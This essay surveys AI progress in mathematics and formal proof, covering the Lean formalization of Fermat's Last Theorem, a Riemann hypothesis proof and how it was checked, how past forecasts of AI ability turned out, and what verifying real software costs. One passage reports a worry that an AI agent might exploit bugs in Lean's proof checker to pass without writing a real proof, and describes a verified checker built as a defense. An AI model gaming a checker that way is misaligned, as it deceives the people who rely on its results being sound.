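The gap between 79% and 25% illustrates a jagged frontier, but it fits the verifier's law poorly. Code that runs a model for users is fairly easy to check, because engineers can measure its speed and compare its outputs with the old version's. Agents still failed at this work three times out of four. A task can be easy to check but hard to do, so checkability is a better guide to how fast AI will improve at a task than to how good it is now. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to greater ability.

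The interviews in OpenAI's report fit the law better. The Rundown AI reports that researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". No program can quickly score whether a research idea is worth pursuing. But the agents may be improving here as well. The researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

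Scientific programming shows a similar split. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes case studies in which agents modernized research software. In one, the agents' new version of a genetics program cut the time to process a stretch of DNA data from 1,610 seconds to 27 and was more accurate. The agents could measure speed and accuracy, but they could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often confidently presented code that contained errors.

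Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of ability to test whether progress has sped up. Three measures showed a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and companies train them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. They jumped ahead of those models and then improved two to three times as fast. All three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

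Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a test in which models must write working machine-learning code in at most five attempts and without outside tools. These answers are also easy to check, because a program scores the accuracy of the resulting code. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not accelerate because companies had not focused their training on this kind of setting, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed an acceleration. If that explanation is right, easy checking makes fast progress possible, but companies still have to choose to train on the task, so the order in which abilities arrive depends partly on their choices.

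### Abilities also rise together

A company that wanted proof to arrive well before hacking would need the two abilities to come apart. So far, most abilities have risen together. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind it. The scale covers both models and tests, much as chess websites rate both players and puzzles. Epoch AI's study of acceleration uses a formula of this type for its mathematics measure:

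**chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, its chance is 88%.

A single number per model predicts scores well, so different abilities must be related. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

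In a separate analysis, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and measured how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models that rank high in mathematics therefore usually rank high in coding too.

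These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on practically any test, so comparing models from across those years will produce a high correlation between two abilities even if they are otherwise unrelated. Rankings may agree much less among models released within a few months of each other. A correlation of 0.68 also leaves more than half of the variation in rankings unexplained, so one model could still be clearly better at proofs and another at attacks.

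Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half of the variation. The second accounted for much less. Models that scored high on the second sum were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and very advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

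One dimension could dominate for two reasons. In what the analysis calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs all the tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

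Other studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found a single general factor in the abilities of language models and one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling). The number depends on which models and tests researchers include. None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's analysis tests formal proof or hacking, so the general correlations are weak evidence of how closely those two abilities are linked.

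Differential development depends heavily on whether the link between proving and hacking is contingent or deep. If it is contingent, a funder could pay for training on proofs and get a better prover without getting a much better hacker. If it is deep, the same training would improve both, so the money would help defenders more if spent on specifications and deployment. Claude Mythos Preview is evidence that programming and hacking, at least, are deeply linked.

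AlphaProof is evidence that a separate prover is possible. Its solver only writes Lean proofs, and nobody could use it to hack a bank. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may give such a specialized model a low score even if it is very capable in its field, so the general pattern does not rule out a narrow system that is far ahead at proofs. But AlphaProof learned from mathematics problems, and a prover for real software would need more of the knowledge that also helps attackers.

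## How far formal proof has lagged behind informal mathematics

AlphaProof writes only in Lean, but most mathematics is informal, written in ordinary language for other people to read. AI models have learned to write this way too. Formal mathematics is code written for a proof checker. An AI can often write a convincing argument for a theorem before anyone can produce a proof that a checker accepts. This delay matters for security because a convincing argument that a program is safe does not verify the program. By late 2026, the delay had shrunk from decades to days for several famous theorems.

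### Contest problems

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 of 42 points. Gold required 29, and 58 of the 609 human contestants won it, according to Google DeepMind. After experts translated the problems, the computation took two to three days.

A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold, as Google DeepMind (2025) announced. OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in the same month with an experimental model that also wrote ordinary prose. Three researchers had started that project only a few months earlier, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

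Formal systems solved almost as many problems that summer. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, proved five of the six in Lean, and Seed-Prover, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, proved four. But people still had to rewrite the questions for these systems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, so they needed more human help than the informal ones.

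PutnamBench tests formal proof alone. Its problems come from the Putnam Competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and are stated in a formal language. In July 2024 George Tsoukalas, one of its makers, told the Lean users' forum that existing methods could solve only one of its 640 problems in Lean. By December 2025 the best score was 462 of 660. Logical Intelligence then reported on its page *Aleph prover* that its new system had solved 637 of 672. It reported 668 two weeks later, and all 672 by August 25, 2026. The August run cost roughly $50,000. The average problem took about six hours and cost about $74, and the most expensive one cost $1,469.

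Written solutions to old Putnam problems have been public for years, so a prover may have partly memorized the arguments. The Putnam exam of December 6, 2025 was a cleaner test because the problems were new. The company Axiom received them from an official proctor as each part began. Its prover solved eight of the 12 in Lean within the exam time and the other four over the following days, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

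### Why formal proofs take longer

Formal proof lags partly because models have few formal proofs to learn from, and partly because even a well-trained model has to write out steps that a human reader would grant. A written solution to a Putnam problem usually fits on a page or two. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 652 lines of Lean and 23 theorems for the first problem, and 1,333 lines and 78 theorems for the third. One proof that people would call obvious took the prover 2,054 lines and more than eight and a half hours.

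Researchers measure this expansion with the de Bruijn factor, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity:

**de Bruijn factor = length of the formal proof ÷ length of the informal proof**

The factor is a poor guide when a proof relies on mathematics that nobody has formalized. A paper can cite an earlier theorem in half a sentence, but in Lean somebody first has to define every object in that theorem and prove it, unless Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, already has them. The mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalize a technical result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled on the forum that the community formalized an eight-page part of the proof in six months. Ten remaining lines took more than a year, because they involved objects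 called Ext groups that Mathlib did not yet have.

Even stating a conjecture formally can be a large project. Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, that stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

When people formalized proofs entirely by hand, the lag was decades long. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colors are enough for any map, but Georges Gonthier's formal proof dates from 2004, according to Buzzard's talk *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. The QED manifesto, a 1993 proposal to formalize mathematics, addressed the objection that extremely hard proofs would take "some utterly ridiculous amount of work", according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

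### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reader's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. The finished proof appeared in May 1995 and ran to 129 pages. Buzzard started a community effort to formalize it in 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. In September 2026, Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic.

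The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents wrote about six billion tokens (word fragments) to produce it. That is about 200,000 tokens and 440 lines of finished code per theorem. The model was general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, gave it only occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority."

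The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and colleagues at Columbia University designed. The platform maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes compiling faster, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it. The agents therefore succeeded because of supporting software, which is one of Forethought's routes for speeding up a useful tool.

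Claude followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so the project is evidence about translating mathematics into formal proof but little evidence about discovering it. When Buzzard tried to compile the code to check the result, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Smaller theorems need far fewer resources. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

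### New theorems with formal proofs

A new theorem has no decades-old informal proof to translate. In May 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians checked and cleaned up the argument themselves, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI later released ten results with Lean proofs, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examines.

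On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had already checked the result. But when an AI supplies both a written proof and a Lean proof, the two may not make the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two Navier-Stokes proofs do not correspond, according to the summary in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The theorem rests on the Lean proof, and readers have to check the written proof separately.

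In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. On October 26, OpenAI published a Lean proof and an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean proof covers a slower algorithm than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

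Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a problem, so this algorithm does not help attackers.

Anthropic posted its own refutation, formalized in Lean, the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its research model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16, so the formal proof came at most 11 days after the idea.

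### The Riemann hypothesis came in Lean first

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, specifies where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, can equal zero. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof developed with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version had run past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it.

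The checking took about a day. Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof eight days before the release, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them on November 21:

1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge used the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work behind it.
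2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it, and all obtained the same file of raw proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and both found a match.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker? Several independently written checkers accepted it.

One of these checkers, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another took under 28 minutes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) ("The Riemann hypothesis reaches its finale! Lean officially certifies Claude's proof"). Maier reports that the official kernel was still checking the complete raw proof on November 22, although the communities' statement already listed it among the checkers that had accepted it. By then Lean's own checker had accepted every module of the code separately, and no check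 had rejected anything.

Con-leche was a response to AI's skill at finding bugs. In the summer of 2026, AI models helped expose a series of flaws in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a flaw to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* of not having seen one do so without being asked. Claude then wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and proved that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean began to include it in October. Defenders answered a new kind of attack with a verified program within a few months. Few other defenders could work so fast, because most programs are larger than a proof checker and have less clear specifications.

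The Riemann proof also helps explain why the Fermat formalization is so long. It has 17 million lines of Lean for 250,000 pages of prose, or 68 lines per page. If a page holds about 40 lines, the de Bruijn factor is less than 2, though the AI-assisted draft may be wordier than a person's. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the ratio is about 100,000 lines per page, because Wiles could cite earlier mathematics that Claude had to formalize. So missing libraries probably account for much more of the Fermat formalization's length than the need to spell out small steps.

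On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading the proof for months. According to Torres, people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. AI can therefore speed up informal checking too, but finding errors in a written proof is easier than showing it has none.

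### The lag in months

| Milestone | Informal success | Formal success | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four color theorem | 1976 | 2004 | About 340 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | May 1995 | September 2026 | 376 |
| AI solves five of six Olympiad problems | July 2025 | July 2025 | Less than 1 |
| Navier-Stokes singularity | September 8, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 0 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted (Anthropic's proof) | October 16, 2026 | By October 27, 2026 | At most 0.4 |
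| Riemann hypothesis | Not published by November 23, 2026 | Released November 20, certified November 21, 2026 | Formal proof came first |

Most of the 376-month lag for Fermat's Last Theorem passed before any AI could have helped. The recent rows may also understate the typical lag, since companies choose which results to showcase and can delay an announcement until the Lean code is ready.

OpenAI's large release of October 6 is a less selective sample. By Buzzard's count, it contained 722 papers, and only about 45% of them came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Supporters of formal proof would expect this, but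 it could easily be chance, since more than half of all the papers had no code.

### Only the formal proof protects a system

Mathematicians lost little by waiting 31 years for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they already trusted Wiles's informal proof. An informal argument is much less useful to someone defending a computer. It leaves out whatever the writer took for granted, and attackers look for mistakes in those places. A programmer who assumes that every list has a third item would probably leave that assumption out of a written argument too.

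A defender can use a proof without understanding it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human being can reasonably claim to understand Alpöge's proof or take responsibility for it. This is a serious complaint in mathematics, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true and to build on the ideas. But a proof that nobody can explain would still be useful to the operator of a water-treatment plant, as long as it rules out the right attacks. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in principle only the existence of the proof matters.

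Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis were unusually easy to state correctly, because Mathlib already contained both statements. It did not contain the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, which Axiom recently proved formally. Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the catalog. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. Most software is closer to the classification than to Fermat's Last Theorem, but a successful proof is weaker evidence for a security specification, because a faulty one can be easy to prove.

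Software also changes, whereas the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem does not. After each update, somebody has to repair the proofs, and engineers have traditionally organized proofs with great care to make that easier. Langley suggests that AI may make much of this care unnecessary, because it can produce a new proof instead. Putnam problems cost an average of $74 each, so a new proof for a small component could be affordable. But the average proof took six hours, and an update may need many proofs. During an attack, a team may have to install the patch first and prove it correct afterwards.

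## How forecasts of AI mathematics compared with what happened

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar award, nearly three decades before the typical AI researcher had expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a comparable open problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November.

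In the timing condition, this surprise brings forward the date AI can do the proofs, but the threat date may have moved too.

### The MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks, each with a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of math competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it.

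The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and just over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, since most people would score below 50%. On June 30, 2022, Google released a model that scored 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the timing as a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic if the contest had closed one day earlier.

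Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without Hypermind's limit on how wide a range forecasters could enter. This provided a check on whether the Hypermind forecasters had not tried very hard, or had looked overconfident because of that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

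Forecasts improved after this surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probabilities for the MATH score in June 2023. The actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judges that the combined forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter predictions, did slightly better than his own across MATH and a second benchmark of multiple-choice exams.

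But forecasters did not always apply the lesson to related questions. A mathematician commenting on Steinhardt's 2022 post was surprised that Metaculus's expected date for an AI to win Olympiad gold had barely moved after the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark.

### Odds on an Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, had argued about that gold medal in November 2021. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an Olympiad between 2022 and 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Both thought it less likely than not, but AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

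Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, had worked out in advance how much credit the winner would deserve:

**credit in bits = log₂(winner's probability for the outcome ÷ loser's probability for it)**

A gold gives Yudkowsky log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit, while no gold would have given Christiano log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about 0.13 bits. Someone who had trusted the two equally should therefore now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, although a gold would still happen about one time in twelve if its true chance were 8%. A commenter objected that this update was far too strong given how little effort either man had put into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

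Christiano also explained that the question was hard because few people had invested in theorem proving, which left almost no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters may face the same difficulty with other neglected defensive tools, which can improve suddenly once someone funds them.

More people answered the Olympiad question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which gathered forecasts from 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field. Others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. They gave these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*:

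| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts scored about 1.9 bits higher than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question by Christiano's formula. The superforecasters did worse partly because they had not kept up with the news. In their first round of forecasts, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Google's 50.3% result, which came out around when that round was due.

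### FrontierMath and the open problems

The MATH benchmark became too easy to separate the best models, so forecasters turned to Epoch AI's much harder FrontierMath. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, joined a panel run by forecasting researchers in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

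Todd gives two main reasons for the error. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. He had also misread low scores. On a benchmark like this, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, but a forecaster who expects it to rise two points every six months would predict 10%.

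He had also expected a wider gap between answering hard questions and having new ideas, as had some mathematicians. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt argued that research draws on more than a finite set of known techniques, and that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. That was a fair description of the models Litt had seen, but the gap closed quickly.

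*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the clearest measure of how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The old average was therefore less than one a year, and the new rate is at least 70 times higher.

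Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a single object settles the question. However, ranking problems by mentions favors those that other papers discuss or assume, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, over obscure ones that may be equally hard.

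AI still fails at most open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, an early count by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that OpenAI's October release had results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it was given. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech et al. very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If unsuccessful attempts cost as much, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That is affordable for a famous conjecture but expensive for proving one property of a small program.

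### Whether the threats came early too

An early prover gives defenders a longer lead only if the threat does not come early by the same amount:

**change in the defenders' lead = how early the proofs come − how early the threat comes**

Suppose forecasters expect the proofs in 2032 and the threat in 2035, a lead of three years. If the proofs arrive six years early, in 2026, and the threat arrives eight years early, in 2027, the lead shrinks to one year even though the mathematics advanced much faster than expected.

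Todd's review suggests that something like this could be happening, because forecasters underestimated AI progress in general. Their forecasts were too low for programming and for METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can finish with a given success rate (80% in Todd's figures). They also underestimated progress on at least one measure of dangerous knowledge in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, and the median answer was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 could already do this in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

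| Ability | Forecast | Outcome | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Just over 50% in June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | About 3 years |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 | More than 1 year |
| Long software tasks (METR) | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 | About 8 months |
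| Virology troubleshooting | After 2030 | 2025 | More than 5 years |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so a gap of a year or two between rows means little. Still, the virology result came earlier than forecast by at least as much as the mathematics results did. If the mathematics results suggest that protection is ahead of schedule, the virology result suggests that the threat is too.

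But answering questions about virology is easier than doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory and found that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results better than biosecurity and virology experts, the reverse of the pattern for mathematics. Forecasts of AI's performance on a written test in biology were therefore off by several years, but the trial gave no sign that AI was helping novices with laboratory work earlier than forecast.

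Forecasts about hacking are harder to compare with what happened, because none of Steinhardt's four benchmarks tested it and the tournament's settled questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress. Programming is the nearest substitute, since Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of its general skill with code. The programming forecasts also predicted progress about a year too late, but that is weak evidence about hacking.

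Forecasters underestimated AI progress in some areas but not all. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* covers a benchmark of AI research tasks on which forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance during 2025. Partway through the year, AI had passed the median human expert but not the best, which was roughly in line with that bold forecast.

The new theorems also do little for defenders directly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of any result in OpenAI's October release, though he expects some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them. Defenders benefit from the skill that produced the theorems, but they still have to write specifications and install the verified software. AI has brought few surprises in practical use. Most forecasters expected no large effects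 on employment or economic output by now, and Todd confirms that there have been none.

### Which misses people remember

AI mathematics is a famous case because forecasters underestimated progress by so much. A different choice of cases gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had resolved by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

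A review published before forecasts come due can also make them look slower than they were. Suppose ten events are forecast for the end of 2026, and five happen a year early and five a year late. A reviewer in October 2026 would find five forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast, because the late events would not yet be overdue. Todd's review has this problem, since it came out in October and covered many forecasts for the end of the year. His own forecast of AI companies' revenue may yet prove too high. But the timing of the review cannot explain a score of 94% where he had predicted 32%.

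The forecasting errors on MATH, the Olympiad and FrontierMath are also not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would learn to reason was likely to get all three wrong.

The tournament is a fairer sample, because its organizers fixed the questions in 2022, before anyone knew which would produce surprises. Of the 172 questions, 38 have settled. Across these, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

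AI's test scores rose sooner than the experts expected, but climate technology advanced more slowly. For 2024, the median expert had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and machines to capture 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air. The actual figures were $7.50 and 10,000 tons. Low-emission technology is the main precedent for deliberately speeding up a protective technology, and people have to build and install it, as they do verified controllers.

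## How much proof real software needs and what AI has now verified

Until 2026, hardly anyone could afford to prove ordinary software correct, so how quickly operators could install proven software mattered little. In the autumn of that year, several teams published machine-checked proofs about widely used programs, and AI had written most of the proofs within weeks or months. How much those results help defenders depends on exactly what the teams proved and how fast the work grows as programs get larger.

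### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, which controls what every other program on a machine may do. CompCert is a compiler, which translates C programs into machine code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale.

According to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of C. CompCert took 6 person-years, and its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

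Both teams proved functional correctness, meaning that the program meets its specification on every input. CompCert's specification requires the machine code to behave as the C program does. If the C program has a security flaw, the machine code will have it too.

A failed proof can take a long time to diagnose because the error message often doesn't show whether the code is wrong, the specification is too strict or the proof took a bad approach.

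### An estimate that grows with the square of the code

An essay on protecting critical software, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, extends these costs to larger programs. It combines three findings from the few studies that exist:

1. The effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.
2. The length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification.
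3. The specification grows roughly in proportion to the code.

Doubling the code therefore quadruples the effort. This is plausible if much of the work comes from parts of a program affecting one another, since ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty parts form 190. With seL4 as the reference project, rounded to 10,000 lines, the estimate is:

**effort in person-years = 20 × (lines of code ÷ 10,000)² ÷ AI speed-up**

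Verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years without AI, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. Even with the work divided perfectly, 40 people would need five years to finish those 200 person-years.

The table applies the formula to three real programs. The last column shows the result if effort grew only in proportion to code size.

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up, proportional growth |
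|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 11 |
| SQLite, a database | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 31 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 8,000 |

One estimate put the work of writing the Linux kernel at 7,500 person-years by 2008. Even with a tenfold speed-up, verifying today's kernel would take about that much work if effort grows in proportion to code size, and thousands of times more if it grows with the square of code size.

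We can't tell from the data which of these is closer. The effort figures come from a single reference project, and Linux is 4,000 times its size. The third finding comes only from components of seL4. The formula also leaves out the work of writing the specification. The seL4 team estimated that the 20 person-years could come down to 8, but this would lower the figure for Linux only from 320 million person-years to 128 million. Using simple proportion instead of the square would lower it by a factor of 4,000.

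If proof effort grows with the square of a program's length, each tenfold speed-up from AI makes the longest program that can be verified only about three times as long. With 7,500 person-years of work on one program, the formula allows about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold speed-up.

The essay predicted that AI would speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years without a major effort to accelerate it. This estimate was a compromise between evidence from contest mathematics, where AI was already around 100 times faster than people, and from programming, where one study had found a 56% speed-up and another a 19% slowdown. The essay therefore advised funders to choose programs well below 500,000 lines unless they were willing to gamble on a much larger speed-up.

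### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

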